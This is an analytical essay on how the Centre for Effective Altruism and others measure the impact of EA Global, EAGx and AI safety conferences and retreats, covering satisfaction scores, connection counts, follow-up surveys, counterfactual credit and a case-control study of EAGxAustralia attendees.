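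The value given to the top band matters even more when many people choose it. At EAGx Mexico City in 2025, 40 percent of respondents valued the event at more than ten times their alternative, and another 38 percent valued it at between three and ten times. Counting the top band as 10, the middle group as 5 and everyone else as 1 gives an average of about 6, while counting the top band as 20 raises the average to about 10. CEA would make its figure of 6 much easier to interpret by publishing the share of answers in each band and the number it assigned to the top one.

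The averages can also hide bad experiences. In the Bay Area in 2024, the answers were slightly higher overall than in Boston a few months earlier, but more attendees said the conference was a worse use of their time than what they would otherwise have done.

A high multiple can mean that the conference was very valuable or that the alternative had little value. For example, a student might get 10 units of value from the conference instead of 1 from their usual weekend, while a senior researcher gets 40 instead of the 20 their work would have produced. Their multiples are 10 and 2, which average 6. Together, though, they got 50 units instead of 21, or about 2.4 times as much, and most of the gain went to the researcher. The average multiple weights both people equally, so it tends to favor events whose attendees would otherwise have spent the time on something of little value.

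The published distributions are consistent with this, though they come from few people. In Mexico City, 78 percent of respondents rated the event at least three times as valuable as their alternative. At the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, which brought together 39 leaders of organizations and projects, 57.1 percent did, according to *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 post event summary*. The two events had almost the same LTR, 8.97 and 8.94, so the leaders seem to have liked their event just as much but to have had more valuable alternatives.

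At Zurich AI Safety Day, which drew people interested in AI safety specifically, 74 percent of survey respondents rated attending at least three times as valuable as other uses of their time. Only 85 people answered, a response rate of 34 percent, and more than a third of participants were new to the field. Some organizations with a booth there rated the event's value between that of an EAGx conference and an EA Global, and some rated it above EA Global. Comparisons between events are probably more reliable than multiples, because people who have been to both events don't have to imagine how else they would have spent their time.

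CEA asked for a similar comparison in the Bay Area in 2024, when it focused the conference on global catastrophic risks. Thirty-seven percent of respondents found it more valuable than a standard EA Global, 34 percent about as valuable and 9 percent less valuable. The remaining 20 percent had not been to a standard EA Global before. This suggests that people working on AI safety may prefer a more specialized conference, but people who care most about other causes had less reason to attend and answer the survey.

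AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research asked the speakers at their Technical AI Safety conference in Tokyo in April 2024 whether taking part had been worth the preparation and the other things they could have done with the time. Of the 19 speakers, 15 replied, and 13 of those said yes. The organizers suggested that speakers who regretted coming might also have skipped the survey. Even if all four who didn't reply would have said no, 13 of 19 speakers (68 percent) were satisfied, slightly below the 70 percent the organizers gave as a minimum.

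The organizers had expected more prestigious speakers to get less out of the conference, but found no such trend. This is weak evidence against the idea that events are worth less to people with better alternatives. But speakers would answer yes whether they gained a little or a lot, so their answers don't show how much they gained, and a sample of 15 people is too small to reveal anything but a very strong trend.

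### Whether satisfaction predicts what people do later

None of these organizers has published a comparison of individual attendees' scores with their later careers. The nearest substantial research is on workplace training, where employers also tend to survey trainees at the end and hope the answers reflect what happens back at work.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) combined 115 correlations from 34 studies. It separated questions about whether trainees liked a course from questions about whether it would be useful in their job. Answers about usefulness correlated more strongly with later job performance than answers about liking did. They also correlated more strongly with it than tests of what trainees had learned did, whether taken straight after the course or later.

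Arthur et al. (2003) see very little reason to believe that how much trainees like their training indicates much about learning, changes in behaviour at work or the benefit to the employer. They base this partly on the earlier work by Alliger and colleagues, so it isn't entirely independent support.

Later research is somewhat more favorable to satisfaction scores. QIC-WD's *Trainee Reactions*, a guide for people who run staff training, summarizes a meta-analysis by Sitzmann, Brown and colleagues (2008), *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions*. According to the guide, reactions predict how much trainees learn, but they are better at predicting gains in motivation and in confidence in one's own abilities. That confidence predicts whether people use what they learned. More motivation and confidence could matter a lot to someone hesitating to apply for an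 AI safety job, so a high score might reflect a real effect on careers even if the attendee met nobody useful.

According to the same summary, trainees react more positively when they believe their employer values them. Their scores thus partly reflect attitudes they already held, as did those of the San Francisco attendees who also recommended effective altruism in general. People also aren't especially good at judging their own progress. Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, found that trainees' estimates of their own knowledge were more strongly related to their motivation and satisfaction than to what they had learned.

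If these results carry over to conferences, the question about time should be a better guide to careers than LTR, because in answering it attendees judge how useful the event was, whereas they might recommend a conference either because it was fun or because it would help a friend find work. But it's unclear how far the results carry over. Trainees usually already have the job that a course teaches a skill for, so they can judge fairly well whether they will need the skill. A conference attendee who wants to change careers depends on what employers and collaborators decide months later, and can't know that when the conference ends.

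Research on conferences themselves offers little help. In *A scoping review about conference objectives and evaluative practices*, Neves, Lavis and Ranson (2012) note that critics often call large conferences an ineffective way to influence policy or practice, but many evaluations were too weak to show whether the critics were right.

CEA doesn't claim that its end-of-event scores measure impact. Its review of the 2024 Bay Area conference originally introduced them as a way to estimate the impact of its events. When a commenter objected that it was much too early to ask about impact, the team changed the wording and said the scores were "decent proxies for overall event quality and value". CEA considers its follow-up surveys better for measuring impact.

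CEA could test whether the scores are related to career moves by linking them to its job record. If survey responses include names, it could check whether attendees who answered 10 in 2023 were more likely to have moved into relevant work by 2026 than those who answered 7, after accounting for experience and previous involvement. Finding no difference would make it hard to justify using the scores as evidence about careers. A clear difference would not prove that the conference caused the moves, since keen people may both give high scores and find jobs.

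## Jobs and collaborations reported in follow-up surveys

Organizers have to survey attendees some months after an event to learn about jobs and joint projects. In CEA's most detailed public attempt, Ollie Rodriguez, who led its Community Events Programme, surveyed people in February and March 2023 about events held in the second half of 2022. About 500 replied, three to eight months after their event. In *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, he used the answers to compare EAGx conferences, which had 3,568 attendees in total, with seven retreats, which had 129.

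About nine in ten replies came from EAGx attendees. If all the replies concerned these events, roughly 13 percent of EAGx attendees and just under 40 percent of retreat attendees answered. The events covered many causes (one retreat was about wild-animal welfare policy), so the survey doesn't give separate results for AI safety, but some of the written answers come from people working in AI safety.

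### The same question months later

When Rodriguez later asked attendees again how many new connections they had made, they gave about the same number as at the end of the event. He averaged the two sets of answers together, which gave 7.1 connections for EAGx and 6.8 for the retreats. The EAGx average is lower than the 7.8 for in-person conferences because it includes a virtual conference.

The stable count suggests that people remember their answers or make the same judgement twice, but it isn't evidence that they used the connections. An attendee can go eight months without contacting someone and still feel comfortable asking them for a favour. Two attendees could each report seven connections at the end of a conference and again in the spring, even if one had started a project with two of the seven and the other hadn't contacted any of them. To tell them apart, CEA would have to ask who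 had followed up, as Sempere suggested.

One commenter on the analysis had been to about five EA Global and EAGx conferences. They said that after six months, the number of people they would really ask for a favor had "basically dropped to zero", but they still considered almost everyone from a retreat about ten years earlier a friend. They thought the connection count favored events where people have many pleasant conversations that they soon forget. This is one person's experience and it conflicts with the survey average, but the people whose contacts had faded may have been the least likely to answer a follow-up survey.

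Rodriguez also introduced the question about impactful connections in this survey. EAGx attendees reported an average of 3.0 impactful connections and retreat participants 2.9, or about four in ten of their total connections. The proportion was similar in CEA's end-of-event survey for the 2024 Bay Area conference, although one might expect it to be lower after several months, once some job leads had come to nothing.

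Rodriguez asked for connections that "might accelerate (or have accelerated)" the attendee's path to impact, so respondents could include people who had not helped them yet. The average of 3.0 mixes help already received with help that attendees hoped for. He gave this figure half as much weight as the plain count in his overall comparison. If he had asked only about connections that had already made a difference, the answers would have been much closer to a career outcome.

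### Points for written answers

The survey had two open questions, one about how the new connections had been valuable and one about any other value that attendees got from the event. Rodriguez read all the answers and gave them points on this scale:

| What the attendee reported | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting a project in a cause area that effective altruists prioritize | 50 |
| Getting a job, an internship or a full-time grant at an organization aligned with effective altruism | 20 |
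| Shifting focus to one of these cause areas | 10 |
| Meeting a collaborator they intend to work with later | 5 |
| Meeting someone who inspired them to take an opportunity or cause more seriously | 1 |

He reduced the score when attendees thought the outcome might have happened without the event. He then scaled the results up to the full number of attendees, as CEA does with connection counts.

An attendee at EAGx Singapore wrote that without the conference they would never have received funding for independent alignment research or had the courage to apply to SERI MATS, a research training programme that later accepted them. If the funding was for full-time work, this story is worth 20 points on the scale before any reduction, and arguably more because the training place was a separate success. Rodriguez reported only that it scored more than 5.

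Another respondent had met AI safety researchers who helped them enter the field and explore research agendas, and was still in touch with them. Entering the field looks like a shift of focus, which is worth 10 points, but Rodriguez scored this response between 1 and 5. Perhaps the respondent had already decided on AI safety, or thought they had a good chance of entering the field anyway. A 50 percent chance would reduce the 10 points to 5.

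A simpler case comes from the 2024 Bay Area conference, held after Rodriguez's survey. An attendee met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, applied, and became a research fellow there. On Rodriguez's scale, this would be worth 20 points before any reduction.

Judgement matters most at the top of the scale. One respondent had started a project with ten new connections, who had met weekly since the conference, but this story also scored between 1 and 5. Rodriguez explained in the comments that a project meant something like full-time work for at least two people for several months, and that he rarely gave the 50 points. His definition is sensible, but someone using only the published scale could have given the group ten times as many points. He acknowledged that other scales would be reasonable and that he might score the answers differently a second time. If a second person had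 scored the same answers independently, it would have been clearer how much the results depended on him.

Many answers got no points, such as meeting a like-minded person, getting interesting career recommendations, or finding people with similar projects who might collaborate in the future. Attendees may still have counted some of these people as impactful connections, so someone could report three impactful connections and score zero. Rodriguez also often wished that people had written more about things they mentioned in passing, such as a growing interest in a career path, and he followed up with several people whose stories seemed important.

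The in-person EAGx conferences averaged about 1.1 points per attendee. This average can't be converted into a number of jobs, because 100 attendees would average 1.1 points if five found jobs and two met future collaborators, or if 22 met future collaborators and nobody found a job.

In the comments, Rodriguez mentions that he gave 18 answers more than 5 points, which is the nearest thing to a count of major outcomes. All 18 came from EAGx attendees, about 4 percent of those who replied. Some of the 18 could be something other than jobs, because a shift of focus can also score more than 5. Lower-scoring answers could also include jobs, because the 20 points for a job would shrink to 4 if the attendee thought they had an 80 percent chance of getting one anyway.

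### A few answers with most of the points

At each event, the three highest-scoring stories accounted for 20 to 55 percent of the points from reported stories. Rodriguez took this as a sign that a few people get a large part of an event's value. But he warned that the result might be circular, because he had expected such a pattern and chose the scale to fit it.

The table uses an invented event to show how much the scale affects the result. Two attendees find jobs, one shifts focus to AI safety, four meet future collaborators and 20 feel inspired. These outcomes are the same in every row, and only the points change.

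| Points for a job, shift of focus, collaborator and inspiration | Total points | Share held by the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 5 and 1 (Rodriguez's scale) | 90 | 56% |
| 5, 5, 5 and 1 (his scale, capped at 5) | 55 | 27% |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 39 | 28% |
| 1 for each outcome | 27 | 11% |

A job is probably worth much more to a career than a moment of inspiration, so giving them equal points would be a poor choice. But nobody knows whether the right ratio is 20 to 1, and the share held by the top three depends heavily on the ratio used.

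At a commenter's request, Rodriguez repeated his analysis with the 18 highest scores capped at 5. EAGx had looked clearly more cost-effective than the retreats in points per dollar, but the cap removed nearly all of that advantage. His revised figures imply that the points above 5 in those 18 scores had made up about a quarter of the EAGx total. He said this sensitivity "isn't ideal", but still thought it reasonable to put a lot of weight on people finding jobs and forming teams, since that is what CEA wants from its events.

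The lack of high scores at the retreats doesn't mean much either. If about 50 participants replied and each had the same 4 percent chance of a high-scoring outcome as EAGx respondents, we would expect two such outcomes, with a 13 percent chance of none. Rodriguez also thought more retreat data might have turned up more such stories.

Another commenter questioned whether rare successes are a good way to judge organizers. Near misses may predict future plane crashes better than past crashes do, because there are so few crashes. Similarly, an event where one attendee happened to find a job may be no more likely to lead to a job next year than an event where nobody did. More common outcomes, such as applications and interviews, could be a better guide, even if each matters less.

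Rodriguez and a commenter also disagreed about incentives. The commenter, who would rather see 50 people inspired than one project started, pointed out that organizers who wanted CEA's money would have a reason to design their events around starting projects. Rodriguez tentatively welcomed this because he thought newcomers should be encouraged to try things. This disagreement is a reason for people judging AI safety events to look at the number of each outcome separately before combining them into points.

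### Learning as a source of value

The written answers also showed that attendees valued more than the people they met. In *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?*, Ollie Rodriguez (2023) reported that an assistant sorted the answers into categories such as new connections, learning about career options and increased motivation. When he combined related categories, more answers fell under learning than under connections. This surprised him because he had specifically asked how connections had been valuable, which should have raised the number of answers about connections.

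The result depends partly on how Rodriguez grouped the categories. Learning includes finding a session interesting as well as learning about careers and causes, and he acknowledged that this grouping favored learning. In the comments, David Moss compared the results with the EA Survey, a separate questionnaire for people in the movement, in which connections came out somewhat ahead of learning for both EA Global and EAGx. That survey asked about people's most important new connections and lessons, so both results can be right. Moss also suspected that people who feel positive about a programme tend to credit it with both.

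Learning at a conference can advance a career without any new connections. An attendee might hear about a fellowship in a talk, apply and get in, and a connection count would miss this. Rodriguez still leaned towards thinking that organizers should focus on connections, because people can find career information online but have few other chances to meet in person. That argument is about what conferences do best, and it doesn't make the count a better measure of what attendees got from them.

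### An AI safety retreat after four months

The AI Safety Europe Retreat offers more specific evidence. It brought 67 people to Berlin for three days in 2023. All of them worked on AI safety or intended to, and about half were students. At the end, participants reported an average of 6.7 connections. *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023) later added the results of a survey sent four months after the retreat, which 36 participants (54 percent) answered.

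| Reported after four months | People |
|---|---|
| Made connections they found useful, for example for research discussions | 26 |
| Started a research collaboration with someone from the retreat | 7 |
| Changed or confirmed which area to work in, partly because of the retreat | 7 |
| Applied to SERI MATS as a result of the retreat | 5 |
| Started a field-building project | 4 |
| Applied for funding | 4 |

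SERI MATS accepted four people into its online training and two into its in-person research programme. Only one of the funding applications had definitely succeeded. One participant left a job to move into AI safety, and another became a teaching assistant on a machine learning safety course.

Wache, who organized the retreat with Carolin Basilowski, was surprised by how much had happened. At the end of the retreat, nine people had said they would start a project as a result. She would have guessed that about five would follow through, but more than nine people had started one. Some participants may have dropped their plans while others came up with new ones, but organizers still can't assume that fewer projects will start than people announce at the end of an event.

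The survey had one free-text question about the retreat's impact, and Wache cautions that her categories for the answers are fairly subjective. People were more likely to mention concrete results than a vague feeling of belonging to a community, though she thought that feeling might matter more. They may also have left out collaborations that were going slowly. She excluded projects and applications that respondents said they would have pursued anyway, so the figures already include a rough adjustment based on their own judgement.

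Because the organizers asked about both connections and collaborations, one can work out a rough ratio. If the 36 people who replied made the average number of connections, they made 36 × 6.7, or about 241. Seven of them reported starting a research collaboration:

7 ÷ 241 = 2.9 percent, or about one report per 34 connections

This ratio uses the average of 6.7 connections from the feedback form at the end of the retreat, but the people who answered four months later may have made more than that. It also counts one collaboration with one new connection for each person who reported collaborating. Someone may have started two, or may have teamed up with a person they already knew well. Some of the seven may be working with each other, in which case there are fewer than seven separate collaborations.

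The ratio would be lower if it included the people who didn't reply and they had started no collaborations. All 67 participants would have made about 449 connections, and seven reports would be 1.6 percent of those. If the people who didn't reply started collaborations at the same rate as the respondents, there would be about 13 reports and the ratio would stay at 2.9 percent.

Nobody has measured this ratio at larger conferences such as EA Global, where it could easily be several times lower than at the retreat. Everyone at the retreat shared a field, most lived in continental Europe or the UK, and they spent three days together in sessions of usually 10 to 20 people. An EA Global attendee might count a researcher in another cause as a connection and never have a reason to work with them. The retreat's ratio would give nearly 800 research collaborations for the 27,000 connections that CEA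 reported for EA Global in 2024, but that figure could be several times too high.

The follow-up also showed that counts of outcomes can miss the help participants give each other. Three people said the retreat had not changed much for them but that they thought they had helped others, and other participants named all three as particularly helpful. Their answers about their own careers suggested that they had gained little from attending, but the retreat might have led to fewer collaborations without them.

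### Stories from the 2024 conferences

CEA now sends follow-up surveys three to four months after every EA Global and EAGx conference. About 5 to 10 percent of attendees answer. For the 2024 Bay Area conference, which had 820 attendees, that would be 41 to 82 people.

CEA has published several AI safety stories from the 2024 surveys, including the new research fellow's. Another attendee, at the Bay Area conference, talked to people at AI safety organizations, applied for several open positions and was eventually offered the job of chief operating officer at a small organization that helps people enter the field. An assistant professor of law met a state legislator at the same conference, and the two began working on a bill about liability for harm caused by AI. The professor also met someone from an AI policy think tank in Washington and later joined its board. In London, an attendee who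 was putting together a team for an AI governance event found another member.

These stories are more informative than a connection count because they describe how a conversation led to a particular result. But it is difficult to attribute a result to a single connection. The attendee with the job offer had applied for several positions after several conversations, and the law professor got two results from one weekend. Some stories also stop before the result. At EAGx Austin, an attendee heard about a chance to co-found an AI governance project and applied, but CEA doesn't say whether the application succeeded.

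CEA presents the stories as illustrations, chosen from people who agreed to share them. It doesn't report how many respondents found jobs, how many applied without success or how many had nothing to report. The stories are good evidence that attendees sometimes find AI safety work through these conferences, but they don't show how often.

### From replies to a number of jobs

Even if CEA published the number of jobs reported, the low response rate would leave a very wide range of possible totals. Suppose a conference has 1,000 attendees, 70 answer the follow-up survey and 10 of them report new jobs. The total is 10 if nobody else found a job, and about 143 (10 ÷ 70 × 1,000) if the other 930 attendees found jobs at the same rate as the respondents.

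The true figure could be anywhere between those numbers. The table shows different assumed job rates for people who didn't answer, each as a multiple of the rate among those who did.

| Job rate among the 930, relative to respondents | Total jobs |
|---|---|
| Zero | 10 |
| A quarter | 43 |
| Half | 76 |
| The same | 143 |
| One and a half times | 209 |

The lower rows seem less likely than the upper ones, because people with a new job have a success to report, while those without one may feel the survey isn't for them. But people who have just started a demanding job may be too busy to answer, so the total could be higher than 143. Even if the 70 respondents were a random sample, chance would leave a range of roughly 80 to 240 jobs.

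The 2023 survey gives a similar range with real figures. Of about 450 EAGx respondents, 18 reported outcomes that scored more than 5 points. The total among all 3,568 attendees would be 18 if no nonrespondents had such outcomes, and about 140 if they had them at the same rate as respondents. Rodriguez's totals correspond to the higher figure because he extrapolated from respondents to all attendees. He listed nonresponse among the ways his results could be wrong.

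One way to narrow the range with fairly little work would be to pick 50 of the 930 at random and keep contacting them until nearly all have answered. If two of the 50 had found jobs, the estimate for the 930 would be about 37, and the total about 47. With so few people, the estimate would still be imprecise, but it would be much more useful than another 50 replies from whoever chose to answer.

The timing of the survey adds further uncertainty. Three to four months may be too short for someone to apply, interview several times and start work, and far too short for a student with a year of university left. A job reported after four months may also not last. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that people counted as successes can turn out to be badly matched to their roles or burn out quickly, and that some may be gone six months later. A second survey after two years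 would pick up late successes and early departures, though probably even fewer people would answer it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent reports add little about jobs that came out of conferences. *A reflection on EA Global London 2025*, published after the June conference, said the team expected to hear more stories over the coming months and would keep studying the event's impact, but it gave no follow-up results. The ten-year figures that CEA published in August 2025 cover attendance, satisfaction, connections and the value of attendees' time, but not the number of jobs or collaborations.

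The closest thing CEA has to a count of jobs is its record based on LinkedIn data. Li and colleagues report that the number of recent participants in high-impact jobs rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025. Roughly 300 people, or around 70 percent of the increase, were earlier participants who had since found new high-impact roles. The rest were professionals who already had such jobs when they first took part. CEA lost access to the data in November 2025 because of a problem at its supplier, so its 2025 figure is partly extrapolated.

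Looking people up avoids the problem that only some people answer surveys, and it can find jobs that start long after a conference. But the record covers all of CEA's programmes and counts anyone who clicked a link in its newsletter as a participant. Li and colleagues also mention that CEA monitors the actions event attendees report taking, to check that additional attendees still benefit, but they don't publish the results.

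The clearest outcome CEA reports for its 2025 conferences is the number of donation pledges. At EA Global in New York, 41 people pledged to give 10 percent of their income and 37 made trial pledges, according to *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026), a progress report by CEA's chief executive and chief of staff. Attendees can sign a pledge at a booth during the conference, so the organizers can count pledges the same day. Zach and Oscar give no comparable number for jobs or research collaborations, and they write that CEA still needs better monitoring and evaluation.

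Rory Fenton joined CEA in January 2026 to lead that work. In February, a reader asked whether CEA had considered measuring its impact in career changes and donations. Fenton replied that this was a top priority. He was still learning about the organization and hoped to have "some defensible ideas on this soon".

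## Whether the careers would have advanced anyway

In CEA's follow-up surveys, some attendees estimate what would have happened without the conference. At EA Global in London in 2024, someone encouraged an attendee to apply to be co-director of a national effective altruism group in Europe. The attendee got the job, and told CEA that before the conference they had been 50 percent likely to apply. An evaluator can use an answer like this to discount the outcome:

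credit to the event = value of the outcome × (1 − p)

p is the chance that the outcome would have happened anyway. If a job counts as one and p is 0.5, the conference gets credit for half a job. Rodriguez adjusted his impact points in this way.

The attendee estimated the chance of applying, which isn't the same as the chance of getting the job. The difference probably doesn't matter here, because the group would presumably have chosen the same person whatever prompted the application. It can matter a lot in other cases. Another attendee in London met a donor who gave about $35,000 to their farmed animal welfare organization, and thought there was a 5 percent chance that they would have met otherwise. By the formula, the conference gets credit for about $33,000. But if the donor would otherwise have given the money to a similar charity, animal welfare work as a whole gained much less.

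Errors in p matter most when p is high. If an attendee says 10 percent and the right answer is 20 percent, the credit is 0.9 when it should be 0.8. If they say 80 percent and the right answer is 90 percent, the credit is 0.2 when it should be 0.1, which is twice too much. EA Global selects people who are already taking steps such as changing careers. Many of them would probably have found relevant work eventually, so their estimates need to be the most accurate.

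### Why attendees misjudge it

Attendees know how they found a job but can only guess how else they might have found it. Someone who first hears of a fellowship at a conference may not realize that a newsletter would have mentioned it two weeks later. A commenter on *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* wrote that people may credit an event with things that would probably have happened anyway, such as learning something, getting funding or getting a job.

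The same commenter described errors in the other direction. An event might lead someone to take a more important problem seriously, but the person might report only that they had a good time and felt more excited. People notice when an event helps them get what they already wanted, but they may not notice or value a change in what they want.

Attendees who liked the conference may also give it too much credit, as Moss suspected, and some may want to please the organizers surveying them. Rodriguez thought event organizers made a similar mistake about their own funding, underestimating their chances of finding money elsewhere if CEA had turned them down.

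CEA could check how accurate attendees' estimates are by asking everyone it accepts, before the conference, how likely they are to apply for a new job in the next six months. If those who later cancel apply for jobs much more often than they predicted, attendees probably also underestimate what they would have done without the event.

### Several programmes, one career

The EAGx Singapore attendee who entered alignment research credited the conference with both their funding and their application to SERI MATS (now MATS). The funder could just as fairly say the research depended on its grant. If the attendee later takes a job at an AI safety organization, MATS can say the job depended on its training.

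All three claims could be true. If the person needed the conference, the grant and the training, then removing any one of them would have prevented the career, so each programme's counterfactual effect is one career. A donor who adds up the three impact reports would then count three careers instead of one. The sum can also be too low. If a university group and a conference both tell a student about MATS, and either would have been enough, then each has a counterfactual effect of zero, although the student needed at least one of them.

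| What the career needed | Effect of removing one programme | Sum of the programmes' claims |
|---|---|---|
| All three of three programmes | One career lost | 3 careers |
| Either one of two programmes | No career lost | 0 careers |

An evaluator can avoid double counting by splitting credit for the career equally, giving each programme a third in the first row and a half in the second. But an equal share doesn't measure what would be lost without the conference, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to close it.

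Giving a conference full credit for a career that others also paid for makes the conference look cheap. Suppose a conference spends $1,000 on an attendee, a funder gives them $40,000 and a training programme spends $30,000 on them. With full credit, the conference's cost per career is $1,000, but producing that career took $71,000. Conferences usually come early in a career and cost little per person, so they benefit more from this accounting than programmes that pay someone to do research for a year.

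### Whether someone else would have got the job

A new job can matter a lot to the person who gets it but little to the field, because the employer might otherwise have hired someone almost as good. In a survey for the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, CEA asked leaders of effective altruism organizations to estimate how much money their organization would need to receive to be indifferent between hiring its first and second choice in a typical hiring round. The average estimates were $50,737 for a junior role and $455,278 for a senior one, according to a January 2025 entry by Rodriguez in *OllieBase's Quick takes*.

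Rodriguez concluded that people with a job offer shouldn't worry much about being replaceable. A commenter compared the figures with the compensation an employer would need to leave the role empty, which was $272,222 for a junior hire and $1,450,000 for a senior one. By that comparison, hiring the second choice instead of the first would lose about 19 percent of the value of filling a junior role and 31 percent for a senior role. On these averages, a conference that brings an employer a slightly better junior candidate has produced about a fifth of the value that "one hire" suggests.

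Few people answered this survey, and their answers varied widely. Rodriguez, who helped build it, warned against reading too much into the exact numbers. Another commenter thought respondents would tend to exaggerate, because they want talented people to apply and because having staff who are hard to replace reflects well on an organization. That would make the true share even lower than a fifth. However, the field gains more than the difference between two candidates if the runner-up takes a different AI safety job, or if the conference helps an employer fill a role that would otherwise have stayed empty.

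### Surveys of people already involved

CEA's events team considers surveys in which people already doing relevant work explain how they got there more reliable than its end-of-event questionnaires. It gives the EA Survey and Open Philanthropy's surveys as examples, and says that people cite EA Global a lot in them. Respondents have had years to see which influences lasted, and they can compare a conference with a podcast or a local group.

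In EA Survey results that one of the survey's researchers shared with CEA, EA Global and EAGx were among the most common sources of important new connections. Respondents named personal contacts and local groups each about twice as often as the conferences. The researcher suggested this could be partly because more people have a local group or a friend in the movement than have been to an EA Global. About 1.6 times as many people had made an important connection at one of the conferences as had learned something important there.

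These answers support the view that connections matter, but the difference isn't large. They also show only how many people named a source, not how much it helped, so a connection that led to a research job counts the same as one that led to some useful advice.

In a comment on Rodriguez's analysis of how attendees get value, Moss reported a strong correlation across the programmes in the EA Survey between the number of people who had interacted with a programme in the past 12 months and the number who called it one of the most important influences on their ability to have an impact (r = 0.8, with an interval from 0.5 to 0.9). Reach alone therefore accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in how often people cited a programme. This makes citation counts harder to interpret, because a conference series that thousands of people have attended will get many citations even if its effect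 on each person is ordinary.

Moss warned that the two questions had different numbers of respondents and that programmes with similar reach could still differ a lot in how often people cited them. The survey also misses people who attended once and left the movement. If a conference inspired half its newcomers and discouraged the rest, most of the newcomers who answered the survey would be those it had inspired.

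CEA wrote that it focuses on the number of new connections because past surveys, "e.g. Open Phil's survey", suggest that connections between people are the key source of impact from its events. The EA Survey researcher asked which result CEA meant. The researcher could remember only a couple of written answers in Open Philanthropy's survey that addressed the question, whereas the EA Survey had included direct questions about connections and learning. CEA replied that it had mostly been referring to the written answers.

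CEA's claim is based on its reading of what people wrote, not on a question that let respondents weigh connections against other benefits. The written answers are still evidence, since they came from people Open Philanthropy thought worth asking, but they don't support a phrase as strong as "key source of impact". A commenter on Rodriguez's cost-effectiveness analysis said the 2020 version of the survey focused on which categories of thing people had interacted with, and wanted in-depth interviews about how those influences had led to good work. Such interviews could show whether a connection helped advance someone's career or only preceded the advance.

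### Attendees and non-attendees in Australia

All of the evidence so far comes from people judging the effects of events on themselves. In *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) instead compared attendees of EAGxAustralia 2023, which they had helped organize, with people who had not attended. They asked both groups the same questions twice, about six months apart, and never asked attendees what the conference had done for them.

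The researchers invited about 300 accepted applicants to fill in the first questionnaire before the conference opened in Melbourne in September 2023. The comparison group was recruited through a mailing list, Facebook groups and personal invitations, and also included accepted applicants who didn't attend. They answered in October and November. About 42 percent of each group dropped out before the follow-up between March and May 2024, leaving 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees. Those 38 attendees were about 15 percent of everyone at the conference.

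The questionnaire had 20 numerical or multiple-choice questions and an open one about respondents' plans for improving the world. Fodor and Tidmarsh used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among attendees) − (change among non-attendees)

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as bad publicity for the movement. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have changed by the same amount if nobody had attended.

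They started at very different levels. For the last three rows of the table, respondents rated how recently they had done something, from 0 (never) to 5 (within the past day).

| Before the conference | Attendees | Non-attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism events attended in six months | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| People in the movement they knew well enough to ask a favour | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| Donations in six months (Australian dollars) | 839 | 2,430 |
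| Last volunteered | 2.46 | 1.43 |
| Last applied for a grant in the movement | 2.19 | 0.43 |
| Last applied for a job in the movement | 2.41 | 0.55 |

Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that there were more students among the attendees and more working professionals in the comparison group. They couldn't check this because they had left out questions about age to keep the survey short.

Six months later, both groups had barely changed. The only significant difference was in donations, which rose by $43 among attendees and fell by $1,263 among non-attendees, an apparent effect of $1,306. Fodor and Tidmarsh don't believe this result. Many Australians donate in June, at the end of the financial year, so an annual donor would have reported a large gift in the first survey and nothing in the second. When they excluded the respondents they suspected of following this pattern, the difference shrank to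 $341 and was no longer significant. Every other measure had a p-value above 0.1, and they say they can rule out effects larger than about 20 percent for most measures.

The question about favours is the most relevant to connection counts because it's nearly the same as CEA's definition of a connection. Attendees at in-person EAGx conferences in late 2022 made an average of 7.8 new connections each. If people in Melbourne had made that many and kept their old contacts too, their average would have risen from 12.9 to almost 21. If the 20 percent limit applies to this question, an increase of more than about 2.6 people is unlikely.

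There are several possible explanations. Attendees may have stopped feeling comfortable asking new contacts for favours, or lost touch with about as many old contacts as they gained. "Know well enough to ask" may also be a slightly stricter test than CEA's. The data are also noisy. One non-attendee reported 200 such people in the first survey and 100 in the second, and Fodor and Tidmarsh replaced both numbers with the group's follow-up average of 5.2. Keeping them would have lowered the comparison group's average by about 2.5 and made the conference look better. Still, the result is a reason to hesitate before assuming that reported connections add to the number of people an attendee can ask for a favour half a year later.

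### What the Australian result can rule out

Several commenters argued that the sample was too small. One calculated that a study with groups of 40 and 38 would have about a 23 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 on the questions with short scales. An 80 percent chance would require about 200 people per group. An average rise of 0.2 could mean that one attendee in five moved up one level, for example from doing something within the past month to doing it within the past week. That would be a useful effect for a weekend conference, and this study would probably have missed it.

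Fodor and Tidmarsh argued that their survey could detect effects of the conference because it could detect differences between the groups at the start. Moss disagreed, since the effect of a conference is likely to be much smaller than the difference between a student and a professional. Fodor accepted that the study couldn't detect smaller effects, but thought the same design would work with a larger sample.

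Another commenter doubted that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the conference, given how different they were. One of the study's authors replied that different starting points are fine as long as the trends are the same. For the study to have missed a large benefit, attendees' involvement would have had to fall without the conference, by roughly as much as the conference raised it, while non-attendees' involvement stayed the same. The author didn't find this very plausible, but admitted it could happen if people go to conferences when their enthusiasm peaks.

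Another objection is that many attendees go every year, so their answers before the 2023 conference would already include the benefits of earlier ones. Their involvement could then stay level even if the conferences were keeping it high. The author answered that the benefits should be greater in the first six months after a conference than in the months before the next one. This is a good answer only if the benefits fade within a year rather than lasting for several. Separate results for newcomers would have helped, and two commenters said that their first EAGx had made the most difference.

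The measures are also a poor guide to careers. Suppose an attendee applies for an AI safety job in October, gets it and stops looking. In April, they would answer that they last applied for a job one to six months ago, or even longer, and the survey would record their success as a decline. The measures can also miss a career change. One commenter had been donating half of their income before they moved into biosecurity research, where they now lead a team and believe they have much more impact. They were already so involved in the movement that a survey of this kind might not have registered much of a change.

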